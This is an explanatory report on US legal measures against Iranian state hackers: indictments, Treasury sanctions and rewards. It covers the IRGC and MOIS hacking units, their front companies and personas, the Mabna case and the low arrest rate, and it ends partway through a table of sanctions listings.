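# Indictments, sanctions and rewards against Iranian hackers: what they do and whether they deter

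## Who hacks for Iran, and what can other countries do about it by law?

Indictments, sanctions and rewards are the main legal measures the United States uses against hackers who work for the Iranian state. Since 2016 US prosecutors have charged Iranians with hacking on the state's behalf, the Treasury has sanctioned many of them, and the State Department has offered up to $10 million for information about them. Allied governments have also made public accusations and imposed sanctions, and in November 2026 French prosecutors requested international arrest warrants. Most of the accused live in Iran and have never appeared in a Western court. They have not been convicted, and Iran routinely denies the operations.

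### The Revolutionary Guards and the intelligence ministry

Western governments trace most of the hacking they blame on Iran to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS).

The IRGC is a military force separate from Iran's regular army. The Israeli research centre Alma, in *IRGC Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps aka Sepah or Pasdaran* (2024), described it as a full army with its own navy, aerospace force and ground forces, along with the Basij militia and the Quds Force, which works abroad. The IRGC also has considerable influence over foreign policy. The MOIS is a civilian ministry and, according to The Record's *US sanctions Iran intelligence agency over Albania cyberattack*, the country's primary intelligence agency. The US Treasury says the ministry and its proxies have been hacking since at least 2007, according to the United States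 Institute of Peace's *U.S. Sanctions Iranian Intelligence Ministry*.

These bodies do not form a single chain of command. USIP counts twelve Iranian intelligence agencies and lists the IRGC's intelligence organisation separately from the MOIS. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that Iran's president does not control the country's hacking capabilities and pointed to cases in which one part of the government had hacked another. Pressure on one agency may therefore have little effect on the others.

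The IRGC's Cyber-Electronic Command (IRGC-CEC) directs its hacking units and their contractors. The US Treasury sanctioned the command in January 2018. In February 2024 it also sanctioned the command's head, Hamid Reza Lashgarian, and five other senior officials over a series of break-ins at American water utilities and other sites (*Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure*). The intruders had taken over programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves, and posted images on their screens. In the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), seven US agencies counted at least 75 compromised devices in that campaign, which began in November 2023.

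US and French authorities say the unit behind those attacks is Shahid Kaveh. "Shahid" means martyr, and the unit is apparently named after Mahmoud Kaveh, an IRGC commander who died in the Iran-Iraq war in 1986. Iran has never acknowledged that the unit exists, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *What is Shahid Kaveh, the Iran cyberunit tied to France's fridge hacking?* (2026). Outside accounts of its leadership do not quite match. The Jerusalem Post relayed an earlier report, based on leaked documents, that Hamid Reza Lashgarian headed "Intelligence Team 13", another name for Shahid Kaveh. French agencies now say he heads the whole command, and they identify Mahdi Lashgarian, one of the officials on the 2024 sanctions list, as a commander of the unit.

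A sister unit, Shahid Shushtari, combines hacking with propaganda. Many Western documents call it Emennet Pasargad, after one of the companies it has used. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported that the unit's alleged overseer is a man named Shirinkar. A Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar was among the officials the Treasury listed in 2024.

The MOIS has its own hackers. In January 2022, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, publicly tied the espionage group MuddyWater to the ministry, according to Security Affairs' *US Treasury sanctioned Iran's Ministry of Intelligence over Albania cyberattack*. The Treasury has linked a second group, APT39, to Iranian intelligence, according to Dark Reading's *US Sanctions Iran Over APT Cyberattack Activity*.

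### Contractors

Contractors do much of Iran's hacking. They are nominally private Iranian companies or teams that work for the IRGC, the MOIS or other state clients. In 2018 and again in 2026, US prosecutors charged alleged members of one contractor, the Mabna Institute, with stealing research. Recorded Future (2024), a threat-intelligence company, found a growing network of such firms in leaked documents and public records. The same people sat on the boards of several firms, and many of these people had served branches of the IRGC.

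According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Designates Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting U.S. Companies and Government Agencies* (2024), managers and key staff at front companies such as Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik know that they work for the IRGC-CEC, but much of the Iranian public does not know that these companies are fronts. Officials said the public should be aware of this, so the announcement was aimed partly at Iranians who might apply for jobs there.

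A company gives a military unit ordinary business cover. In the FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024), US and Israeli officials said Shahid Shushtari used one firm, Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan, to handle personnel and finance. The group also set up two web-hosting businesses, Server-Speed and VPS-Agent, which bought server space from European providers, including one in Lithuania, and passed it to the group's hackers. An investigator who traced an attack to its server would find what looked like a small hosting reseller with an anonymous customer.

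### Personas

A persona is a false public identity, often a supposed activist group, that state hackers use to claim attacks. CyberAv3ngers is the best-known persona of Shahid Kaveh. The hackers can stay silent when they spy, but sabotage and leaks frighten people only if somebody takes credit, and a persona lets a state do that without admitting its role.

Shahid Shushtari has used many personas. From April 2024 it used one called Cyber Court to promote the activities of several apparently independent pro-Palestinian groups, including Makhlab al-Nasr and Zeus is Talking, which the FBI and its partners concluded it also ran. During the Paris Olympics it threatened Israeli athletes under the name "Regiment GUD", imitating a real French far-right group. In December 2023 it broke into a US streaming company under the name "For-Humanity" and broadcast an AI-generated news anchor. The FBI also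 judged that the group mixes real intrusions with exaggerated or invented ones, so a claim made under one of its personas is poor evidence that an attack took place.

The MOIS uses the same method. In March 2026 the Justice Department (2026) seized four web domains that it said the ministry had used to claim attacks, publish stolen data and call for the killing of journalists and dissidents. Two carried the name of Handala, a persona that had just claimed a destructive attack on an American medical technology firm. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reported that Handala's site was back online a day later.

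A single hacking team can easily have ten names, including military names, company names, personas and the code names that security firms give the activity they observe. When the State Department advertised a reward for information on Shahid Shushtari in August 2025, it complained that the unit "has many names, but only a few addresses", according to Iran International.

| Name used here | Answers to | Other names | Who gives them |
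|---|---|---|---|
| IRGC-CEC | IRGC | IRGC Electronic Warfare and Cyber Defense Organization | Treasury Department |
| Shahid Kaveh | IRGC-CEC | CyberAv3ngers, Cyber Isnaad Front, Soldiers of Solomon, Mr. Soul, APT Iran, Hydro Kitten, Storm-0784, Bauxite, UNC5691, Intelligence Team 13 | FBI, Dominican Republic Post, The Jerusalem Post |
| Shahid Shushtari | IRGC-CEC | Companies: Emennet Pasargad, Eeleyanet Gostar, Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan, Net Peygard Samavat. Code names: Cotton Sandstorm, Marnanbridge, Haywire Kitten, UNC5866 | FBI, CyberScoop |
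| Mehrsam Andisheh Saz Nik (contractor) | IRGC-CEC | Formerly Mahak Rayan Afzar; associated with the group Tortoiseshell | Treasury Department |
| MOIS | Iranian government | VAJA, formerly VEVAK | Security Affairs |
| MuddyWater | MOIS | Seedworm, TEMP.Zagros | Security Affairs |
| Operators of Handala | MOIS | Handala Hack Team; also ran the sites Justicehomeland and Karmabelow80 | Justice Department |

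### Attribution, secret and public

Before a government can charge or sanction anyone, it has to work out who carried out the attack. This finding, whether public or secret, is called attribution. Investigators usually start with the machines used in the attack, then work towards the people who used them and the organisation that employs those people.

The French investigation of October 2026 shows what kind of evidence can link an attack to Iran. Attackers broke into the refrigeration systems of about 700 French shops and other businesses and raised the temperature, which spoiled food and, the authorities said, caused at least 15 fires. Investigators found Farsi text in the material the attackers left behind. They also recognised tools, and servers that had been used to scout other industrial equipment (Martin 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). In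 an earlier case, an attempt to hijack advertising screens during the 2024 Olympics, the evidence was connections from two Iranian internet addresses and a trail of social media accounts. Iranian hackers have also carelessly left their names and email addresses in malware code and domain registration records, as Anderson and Sadjadpour found.

Any one of these clues could be planted or coincidental, so investigators rely on many that support the same conclusion. Governments may also have intercepted messages or human sources that they will not disclose, so outsiders can check only part of the case. Linking a hacker to his superiors is harder still. Anderson and Sadjadpour were highly confident that the attacks they studied were coordinated with the Iranian government, but they could not tell at what level the attacks had been authorised.

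A government that identifies hackers can keep the finding secret, which protects its sources and lets it continue watching them. It can also warn a victim privately. Going public gives up some of those advantages but adds political pressure and informs defenders. The delay before going public varies. The FBI learned in mid-2024 that Emennet Pasargad was using a new company name and published this on 30 October. France named Shahid Kaveh four weeks after the October 2026 attacks.

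When France accused Russia of espionage in July 2026, its security and intelligence agencies published a joint technical report on the same day as the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France*. In the Iranian case, the agencies again published a report, the foreign minister made the accusation in person, and the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, the only one of these steps that can lead to a trial. Iran called the accusations "baseless and biased" in a statement that did not mention Shahid Kaveh, the Dominican Republic Post reported.

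### Charges, sanctions and rewards

The United States has gone beyond public accusation with three measures. An indictment is a formal criminal charge approved by a grand jury, which is a panel of citizens. The Treasury designates a person or body by adding them to its sanctions list, which freezes their assets under US jurisdiction and bars Americans from dealing with them. The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme pays for information on terrorists and on hackers working for foreign governments.

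American officials often use indictments, sanctions and rewards together. On 23 April 2024 the Treasury sanctioned two Iranian companies and four men for hacking on behalf of the Revolutionary Guards' cyber command (IRGC-CEC), and prosecutors unsealed an indictment of the same four men. When it announced the charges, the Justice Department directed anyone who knew where the men were to the rewards programme. Iran's foreign ministry dismissed the sanctions as "baseless labels", according to Crisis Group (2024), a conflict-research organisation.

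Indicted hackers can avoid prison by staying in Iran, because Iran does not hand over its citizens and American police cannot arrest them there. They lose that protection if they leave. By 2018, Anderson and Sadjadpour noted, a third country had already extradited to the United States one hacker involved in the theft of military secrets. Alongside the 2024 charges, the Justice Department warned of "arrest and prosecution or a lifetime as an international fugitive".

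The legal measures also stop short of force, unlike Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. By charging or sanctioning hackers, a government can answer an attack with more than a diplomatic protest and with much less risk of escalation than if it used force. Since early 2026 the legal measures have run alongside open hostilities, which the FBI and its partner agencies think are the likely reason for a recent rise in Iranian attacks on American infrastructure. The fighting makes it harder to isolate the effect of the legal measures.

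### What it would mean to deter a hacker

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening a penalty afterwards. For example, a hacker might turn down an assignment because a criminal charge could get him arrested on a trip to Europe. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. A water company can take its controllers off the public internet, as the FBI and its partners advised in 2026, so that intruders can't reach them from there. Charges, designations and rewards deter mainly by punishment. Public attribution can also help with denial, since American agencies often publish the attackers' internet addresses and methods along with their names.

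Criminologists also distinguish specific deterrence, which affects the person punished, from general deterrence, which affects everyone else. Sanctions have a specific effect if a programmer on the sanctions list leaves his company and asks the Treasury to remove him, and a general effect if a computer science student in Tehran reads about his case and declines a job at the same company. Anderson and Sadjadpour suggested that indictments might work as general deterrence by putting off talented Iranians who hope to travel or emigrate. They expected indictments to do little else, and described legal action against such small groups as more symbolic than disruptive.

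The American government has set itself a higher standard. The Treasury Department wrote in 2024 that the purpose of sanctions is "not to punish, but to bring about a positive change in ...". Naming people may have affected their own behavior, their units' and their government's differently. A hacker can quit while his unit hires a replacement, and a unit can shrink while the government moves the work to another agency. Anderson and Sadjadpour saw Iranian campaigns fade away, often after researchers had exposed them, but hackers who drop out of sight may have stopped or may have registered a new company.

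## How does a US indictment work when the accused cannot be arrested?

When the United States indicts a hacker in Iran, the case usually stops after a public accusation and an arrest warrant. Federal courts do not begin a trial without the defendant, so prosecutors cannot convict someone who stays away. The charge stays open until the hacker travels to a country that will arrest him, or until prosecutors drop it.

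### From investigation to warrant

The FBI investigates, often for years. Unlike a public attribution, a criminal case needs evidence that prosecutors can show in open court. Machtiger (2022), in *Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors*, found that the Justice Department tended to avoid charges when the evidence was too thin, when it was unclear whom to charge, or when a case would expose sources and methods. He counted about fifteen US indictments of hackers tied to foreign states. A Council on Foreign Relations database that he cites listed 155 suspected state operations against American targets between 2005 and 2020, 32 of them Iranian. One indictment can cover several operations, but most of the 155 probably led to no charge.

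American technology companies hold some of the evidence. In *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for 'Hack-and-Leak' Operation*, the Justice Department announced charges over the hacking of Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign and thanked Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Meta. The accused allegedly opened fake email accounts in the names of prominent Americans and broke into real ones. Email providers can often see where a user logged in from.

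Prosecutors then take the evidence to a grand jury, whose 16 to 23 members meet in private and hear only the prosecution's side. At least 12 must find probable cause to believe that the accused committed the crime, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed to convict at trial. Almost none of the Iranian cases has gone further, so defence lawyers have hardly ever had the chance to challenge the evidence. The department says in its announcements that the charges are only allegations and that the defendants are presumed innocent.

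A court can keep an indictment secret, or sealed, after the grand jury approves it. The Justice Department's first charges against the Mabna Institute (*Sealed Indictment*, 2018) and its charges against two men from Emennet Pasargad (*Sealed Indictment*, 2021) both started out sealed. The court also issues arrest warrants. The FBI can then ask Interpol, the international police organisation, for a red notice, which is a request to police forces worldwide to find and hold a suspect.

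While the charge is sealed, the accused does not know about the warrant and may travel. Prosecutors give up this advantage when they unseal the indictment, but they can then name the hackers in public, alongside any sanctions and rewards. Publication can also help victims. Before the first Mabna charges were unsealed in March 2018, the FBI gave foreign police forces details of the victims in their countries. On the day of the unsealing, it told companies which weaknesses the hackers had used, according to the Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*. Geoffrey Berman, then the US attorney in Manhattan, in effect warned the nine men to stay at home when he said they were "no longer free to travel outside Iran without risk of arrest".

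Supporters of the policy argue that an indictment is worth publishing even if nobody is arrested, because it gives the public an attribution it can trust and gives victims some recognition, as Machtiger recounts. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, doubted in Dark Reading's *The No Good, Very Bad Week for Iran's Nation-State Hacking Ops* that indictments and sanctions alone would change Iranian leaders' decisions, but he thought they could make hackers worry about what else the Americans knew and spend time on secrecy.

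A warrant is useful only if prosecutors obtain it before the suspect travels. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The men had diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow. Machtiger notes that American prosecutors charged them months later, when they were already out of reach.

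### What prosecutors have to prove

Most of the Iranian cases rest on the same four charges: computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy.

For the usual form of computer fraud, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally got into a computer without permission and obtained information from it. In the Mabna case, they also alleged that the defendants acted for financial gain and that the information was worth more than $5,000, either of which raises the maximum sentence to five years. Deliberately damaging a computer can bring ten years, and prosecutors added that charge against two of the three men in the Justice Department's *State-Sponsored Iranian Hackers Indicted for Computer Intrusions at U.S. Satellite Companies*.

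Wire fraud is the use of a message sent across state or national borders to carry out a scheme to obtain money or property by lying. A phishing email that tricks a professor into giving up a password can qualify. The maximum sentence is 20 years, four times the usual maximum for computer fraud, which probably helps explain why prosecutors charge it so often.

Aggravated identity theft means knowingly using a real person's identity while committing another serious crime. It carries a mandatory two years in prison on top of any other sentence. Prosecutors said in *Justice Department Charges Four Iranian Nationals for Multi-Year Cyber Campaign* that one defendant, Hossein Harooni, had used a copy of a real person's passport to hide his part in obtaining servers.

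To prove a conspiracy, prosecutors must show that the defendants agreed to commit a crime and knew what they were agreeing to. They do not have to show that each defendant broke into anything himself, which matters when a team divides up the work. One Mabna defendant, Sajjad Tahmasebi, is accused of surveying university networks and keeping lists of stolen passwords, and a conspiracy charge makes him answerable for the whole scheme.

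None of the four charges depends on who employed the hacker. Prosecutors could convict every Mabna defendant without proving that the IRGC had ordered the hacking, so a trial might never settle whether it did, which is the question that matters most to diplomats. In the Trump campaign case, however, prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to give material support to the IRGC, which the State Department had designated a foreign terrorist organisation in April 2019. To win on that charge, they would have to prove the link to the IRGC.

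### The main cases

The public cases began in March 2016, when the Justice Department charged seven employees of two Iranian companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad. The department's *Seven Iranians Charged for Conducting Cyber Attacks Against U.S. Financial Sector* said the companies worked for the Iranian government, including the IRGC. The men allegedly launched more than 176 days of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until customers cannot reach it. The attacks hit at least 46 financial institutions and companies, according to Reuters' *The White House Just Indicted 7 Iranian Hackers* (2016). PYMNTS reported that one of the seven was also charged with accessing the control system of the Bowman Dam in New York State in August and September 2013.

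In September 2020 the Justice Department unsealed three indictments in three days. The first accused an Iranian, Behzad Mohammadzadeh, and a Palestinian, Marwan Abusrour, of defacing American websites, apparently in revenge for the US killing of the IRGC general Qasem Soleimani that January. The second accused Hooman Heidarian and Mehdi Farhadi of stealing hundreds of terabytes of data, "sometimes at the behest" of Iran's government, according to the department's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Cyber Theft Campaign Targeting Computer Systems*. Prosecutors said the pair also offered stolen data for sale to customers, including Iran, which makes them hard to class as either state hackers or ordinary criminals.

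The third indictment concerned satellite and aerospace companies. Said Pourkarim Arabi, a member of the IRGC, and two other men allegedly impersonated Americans who worked in the industry to send malicious links. At one point they had a list of more than 1,800 target accounts.

The four men charged in April 2024 were accused of a similar scheme against defence contractors, in which they often posed as women online to win their targets' trust. They compromised more than 200,000 employee accounts in the attack on one victim. One of the four, Reza Kazemifar, allegedly also worked for the IRGC's electronic warfare organisation from 2014 to 2020. The court had unsealed an indictment of another, Alireza Shafie Nasab, eight weeks before the April charges.

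The Trump campaign case followed in September 2024. Prosecutors said that three IRGC employees had spent several years breaking into the accounts of former officials, including one responsible for Middle East policy when Soleimani died. In May 2024 they allegedly used some of the same infrastructure against Trump's campaign. They emailed stolen material to people they believed were connected to Joe Biden's campaign, none of whom replied, and then offered it to journalists.

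| Charges made public | Alleged employer or client | Alleged victims | Dates of alleged conduct | Time from last dated act to publication | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | ITSecTeam and Mersad, for the IRGC and other state bodies | At least 46 financial firms; Bowman Dam | Late 2011 to September 2013 | 2.5 years | 0 of 7 |
| March 2018 | Mabna Institute, for the IRGC and other clients | 320 universities, 47 companies, US agencies, the UN | 2013 to December 2017 | 3 months | 0 of 9 |
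| 15 September 2020 | None named | Websites hosted in the US | 2020 | Under 9 months | 0 of 2 |
| 16 September 2020 | Sometimes the Iranian government | Targets in the US, Europe and the Middle East | – | – | 0 of 2 |
| 17 September 2020 | IRGC | Satellite and aerospace companies | July 2015 to February 2019 | 19 months | 0 of 3 |
| 2021 | Emennet Pasargad | American voters before the 2020 election | August to November 2020 | About 1 year | 0 of 2 |
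| April 2024 | Mahak Rayan Afraz, a front company | More than a dozen US companies; the Treasury and State departments | 2016 to April 2021 | 3 years | 0 of 4 |
| September 2024 | IRGC | Trump campaign, former officials, journalists | January 2020 to August 2024 | 1 month or less | 0 of 3 |
| August 2026 | Mabna Institute, for the IRGC and other clients | 322 universities, 53 companies, US agencies, the UN | 2013 to December 2017 (university campaign) | 8 years 8 months | 0 of 17 |

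The delay between the last alleged act and the indictment varies from weeks to more than eight years. The two election cases were among the quickest, and in September 2024 prosecutors published the charges during the campaign. They took longer over the banks and the defence contractors. Victims often waited longer than the table shows, because many attacks started well before the last alleged act. The attacks on the banks began more than four years before the indictment in that case, and the first break-ins at universities about five years before theirs.

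The table leaves out two cases. In July 2017 prosecutors charged two Iranians over the theft of software from a company in Vermont. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (February 2019) charged four Iranian hackers alongside Monica Witt, an American accused of passing defence secrets to Iran. One of the four, Behzad Mesri, was already facing charges over the hacking of the television company HBO and is also a defendant in the latest Mabna case.

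### The Mabna case, 2018 and 2026

Prosecutors say that Gholamreza Rafatnejad and Ehsan Mohammadi founded the Mabna Institute in about 2013 to get foreign research for Iranian universities and scientific organisations. Its hackers read about a professor's interests and published articles, then sent an email that appeared to come from a professor at another university. The email said that the sender had enjoyed one of the target's recent articles and wanted to read others. Links in the email led to a copy of the login page of the target's own university, at a web address that closely resembled the real one. Professors who assumed they had been logged out typed in their passwords, which the hackers recorded.

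The hackers targeted more than 100,000 accounts this way and got into 7,998, including 3,768 at American universities. One man, Mostafa Sadeghi, allegedly broke into more than 1,000 by himself. The hackers used the accounts to copy about 31.5 terabytes of journals, theses and electronic books from university libraries.

The stolen research went to the IRGC and to paying customers. Abdollah Karima, a businessman, allegedly sold papers through a website called Megapaper and had contracts with several Iranian public universities. A second site, Gigapaper, sold access to professors' accounts, which let customers search foreign libraries directly.

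The hackers used a cruder method, called password spraying, against companies and government agencies. They collected employees' names and email addresses from the internet and tried common passwords on each account. Once inside, they copied whole mailboxes and often set up rules that forwarded future messages to themselves. The victims included the US Department of Labor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the United Nations.

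Prosecutors published much less detail about the IRGC's involvement than about the hacking. They wrote that Rafatnejad had a contact at the IRGC who funded parts of the university campaign, but they did not name the contact or give the amounts. They may have more evidence that they would produce only at a trial.

The $3.4 billion figure in the charges is what American universities spent on obtaining and accessing the kind of data that the hackers took. It does not measure the universities' losses, because they still had the data afterwards.

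On 18 August 2026 the Justice Department unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It has twice as many counts and nearly twice as many defendants, but the alleged theft from universities is almost the same (*17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, 2026).

| | March 2018 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 9 | 17 |
| Counts | 7 | 14 |
| US universities | 144 | 144 |
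| Foreign universities | 176 | 178 |
| US companies | 36 | 42 |
| Foreign companies | 11 | 11 |
| Data taken from universities | 31.5 terabytes | 31.5 terabytes |

Nine of the 17 defendants were in the original 2018 indictment. The first seven counts cover the same types of crime as the seven counts from 2018, and prosecutors have added seven of the eight new men to them. Counts eight to ten appear to concern the HBO hack, since they name the five men accused of helping Mesri with it. They do not name Mesri, probably because prosecutors had charged him separately with stealing HBO's material and demanding about $6 million in Bitcoin. The last four counts name Keyvan Fayaz, Saber Shahbazi Ballojeh and Mojtaba Galekuhi. These counts seem to concern intrusions at companies and at least two government bodies that cost the victims more than $20 million to investigate and repair.

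Charges could appear in 2026 over a university campaign that prosecutors date to 2013–2017 partly because the case was already open. Prosecutors had charged the original nine by March 2018, within a few months of the last alleged break-in, and the case stayed open because nobody had been arrested. They could keep investigating and add people as they identified them. They labelled the new version of the indictment "S2", which normally means a second replacement, so there was probably another version in between.

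The charges became public in August 2026, but the grand jury may have approved them much earlier. Prosecutors generally have five years after a federal crime to file charges, so for a campaign that ended in December 2017, the limit for newly added defendants would normally have run out at the end of 2022. But a grand jury could have charged them in time and the court could have kept the indictment sealed. Federal law also lets a court pause the time limit for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from abroad, and the limit does not apply to people fleeing from justice. The department did not say which of these applied or when the grand jury voted. It also gave no dates for the intrusions behind the last four counts, so some of that conduct may be more recent.

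The Justice Department said it would pursue such people "for as long as it takes". Iran's representatives at the United Nations did not immediately respond, according to Vicens (2026), in *DOJ unseals new charges against 17 hackers in Iran-backed campaign*. Ten of the 17 hackers charged, including Mesri, had already faced American hacking charges.

### The Iranians who reached an American court

Nima Golestaneh is the closest the United States has come to bringing an Iranian state hacker to court. He is apparently the extradited hacker Anderson and Sadjadpour mentioned. He rented servers in other countries so that his partners could hide their location. In October 2012 one of them used those servers to break into Arrow Tech, an engineering company in Vermont, and steal its software, which was subject to US arms export controls.

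An arrest can become part of a wider political bargain, even in a country that cooperates. Interpol issued a red notice for Golestaneh, a university student, at the FBI's request, and Turkish police arrested him in Istanbul in November 2013. Turkey took 15 months to hand him over. The extradition came while Turkey was pressing the United States to return the cleric Fethullah Gülen, as Daily Sabah's *Turkey extradites hacker to US, readies to officially demand Gülen's extradition* (2015) pointed out.

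Golestaneh pleaded guilty in December 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Man Pleads Guilty to Facilitating Computer Hacking of Vermont Company*. He was free within about six weeks, after President Obama pardoned him and six other Iranians in a January 2016 prisoner swap that also freed four Americans from Iran. American officials said all seven had decided to stay in the United States for the time being, The Washington Times (2016) reported.

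In July 2017 prosecutors charged Golestaneh's two alleged partners, Mohammed Reza Rezakhah and Mohammed Saeed Ajily (Justice Department, *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company*). The indictment described Golestaneh's role and mentioned that Ajily had received certificates of appreciation from Iranian government and military bodies. In *Why One of the Swapped Prisoners Did Not Return to Iran* (Export Law Blog, 2017), the lawyer Clif Burns guessed that Golestaneh had informed on the other two, which would explain both the pardon and his reluctance to go home. This is plausible, but neither Golestaneh nor the government has confirmed it. If Burns is right, Golestaneh's arrest led to charges against two more people, whom prosecutors could not arrest.

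Sina Gholinejad was a criminal with no known state employer. He and his partners used ransomware called Robbinhood, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Their 2019 attack on Baltimore cost the city more than $19 million and disrupted services such as water billing for months. Bulgarian authorities helped the FBI collect evidence, according to the Justice Department's *Iranian Man Pleaded Guilty to Role in Robbinhood Ransomware*.

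A grand jury indicted Gholinejad in April 2024, but the court kept the charge sealed. Officers arrested him at Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina on 10 January 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robbinhood ransomware hacker pleads guilty to charges stemming from 2019 attack*. Insurance Journal's *Iranian Pleads Guilty in US to 2019 Baltimore Ransomware Attack* (2025) noted that the indictment became public only when he pleaded guilty that May, and that the circumstances of his arrest were still unclear. He faced up to 30 years in prison. He would probably have avoided American airports if prosecutors had publicly named him as wanted in 2024.

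Even if prosecutors kept a charge secret, they might not catch the suspect. An IRGC employee may have little reason or permission to travel to the West, though a ransomware criminal with money to spend may have more. The Justice Department's *United States v Savandi and Mansouri Indictment* (2018) charged Faramarz Shahi Savandi and Mohammad Mehdi Shah Mansouri with computer extortion, but neither has appeared in court.

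The arrest rate for alleged state hackers is therefore very low, at one in 44, or about 2 per cent. Leaving out the website defacements, the cases in the table involve 38 different people whom prosecutors link to the Iranian state as an employer or a customer. The Witt case adds three hackers, not counting Mesri again, and the Vermont case adds Rezakhah and Ajily. There is no public record that any of these 43 people, all charged publicly since March 2016, has been arrested. Golestaneh, who was arrested, brings the total to 44. Sealed cases could change the figure, since nobody outside the government knows how many other Iranians are named in sealed warrants.

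## What do Treasury sanctions do to a hacker in Iran?

The US Treasury can put a hacker on its sanctions list without arresting him or proving anything in court. Sanctions probably have almost no direct effect on a salaried officer in Tehran with no money abroad. A contractor who does business outside Iran has more to lose, and a foreign company that supplies him may have the most.

### How the Treasury puts someone on the list

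The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president restrict foreigners' property and payments after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The president does this through executive orders, which describe the conduct that can get someone sanctioned. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides who fits the description. Against Iranian hackers, it has mostly used orders on cyberattacks, terrorism and human rights abuses.

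Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015, covers cyberattacks from abroad. To sanction someone under it, OFAC has to find that the conduct threatened American national security, foreign policy or the economy, and that it involved a particular kind of harm, such as an attack on computers that support critical infrastructure or the theft of data for profit. Later amendments made this easier. When OFAC listed the MOIS in 2022, it had to find a "significant threat", according to the Treasury statement that USIP reproduced, but by August 2026 any threat was enough. The change may have mattered for Arman Kahzadian, whom OFAC listed that month. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* described only one theft by him, the takeover of a Bitcoin wallet holding more than $30,000.

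Under the terrorism order, 13224, OFAC can list the leaders and officials of a group it has already sanctioned, and anyone who acts for that group, without connecting them to a particular hack. It listed the six IRGC-CEC officials in February 2024 for holding senior positions in the command, so it did not have to show that any of them had tampered with a water utility's controller. The link to the sanctioned group can also be indirect. According to the Treasury Department, OFAC listed Hossein Harooni in April 2024 for acting for a front company, Dadeh Afzar Arman, which it listed the same day for acting for the IRGC-CEC.

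OFAC needs only "reason to believe" that someone meets the criteria for sanctions, which is far less than prosecutors need for a conviction. It can rely on press reports, intelligence and classified material that the person never sees. It gives no warning, because he could use the time to move his money. He can sue in an American court afterwards, but judges generally uphold a listing if OFAC's file reasonably supports it.

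The lower standard helps explain why OFAC has listed people whom prosecutors have not charged. In September 2022 it listed ten men over ransomware attacks, but prosecutors unsealed charges against only three of them, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors for Roles in Ransomware Activity* (2022).

### What a listing forbids

The freeze covers the hacker's property in the United States and any of his property that an American person or company holds elsewhere. He still owns it but cannot use or sell it, and whoever holds it must report it to OFAC. Americans may not give him money, goods or services, or accept any from him, unless OFAC grants a licence or an exemption applies. The ban also covers payments that pass through the United States. Most international dollar payments do, because foreign banks usually settle them through accounts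 at American banks.

The freeze also applies to any company in which listed people together own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on the list. Two listed partners with a quarter of the shares each would be enough. The freeze does not automatically apply to a company that a listed person only runs, but OFAC can add the company by name, as it did with Afkar System, an Iranian firm whose managing director, Ahmad Khatibi, was one of the ten men in the ransomware case.

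The 50 per cent rule is much less useful against a contractor that can change its name and register under another owner. An American company that checks a new customer against the sanctions list will find nothing if the customer is a front company set up last month.

Secondary sanctions let the United States penalize foreigners who deal with a listed person outside the country. A foreign bank that knowingly handles a significant transaction for a listed Iranian can lose its accounts at American banks, and with them its usual means of making dollar payments. Other foreigners can end up on the list themselves. OFAC marks the entries that carry this risk. For example, the entry for Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, in BankersOnline's *New and updated designations* (2022) includes the words "Subject to Secondary Sanctions".

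A listing has no end date. To get off the list, a person can petition OFAC and argue that it made a mistake or that his circumstances have changed, for example because he has resigned. The Treasury mentions this option at the end of nearly every announcement and says that it wants to change behaviour. But a former MOIS hacker in Tehran would have to send the American government evidence about his work for an Iranian intelligence agency, which Iranian security officials could treat as spying if they found out. Removal is therefore a realistic incentive mainly for people who have already left Iran.

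### The main listings

OFAC has listed Iranian hackers and their employers in many rounds. These are the main ones since 2018.

| Date | Whom OFAC listed | Legal ground | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2018 | IRGC-CEC | Human rights (Order 13606) | Belonging to the IRGC; trying to block Iranians' access to Western media |
| 23 March 2018 | Mabna Institute and 10 people | Cyberattacks (Order 13694) | Theft from universities; theft and extortion at HBO |
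| 17 September 2020 | Rana Intelligence Computing, the hacking group APT39 and 45 people | Human rights (Order 13553) | Spying on dissidents, journalists and travel companies for the MOIS |
| 9 September 2022 | MOIS and its minister, Esmail Khatib | Cyberattacks (Order 13694) | Attack on Albanian government systems |
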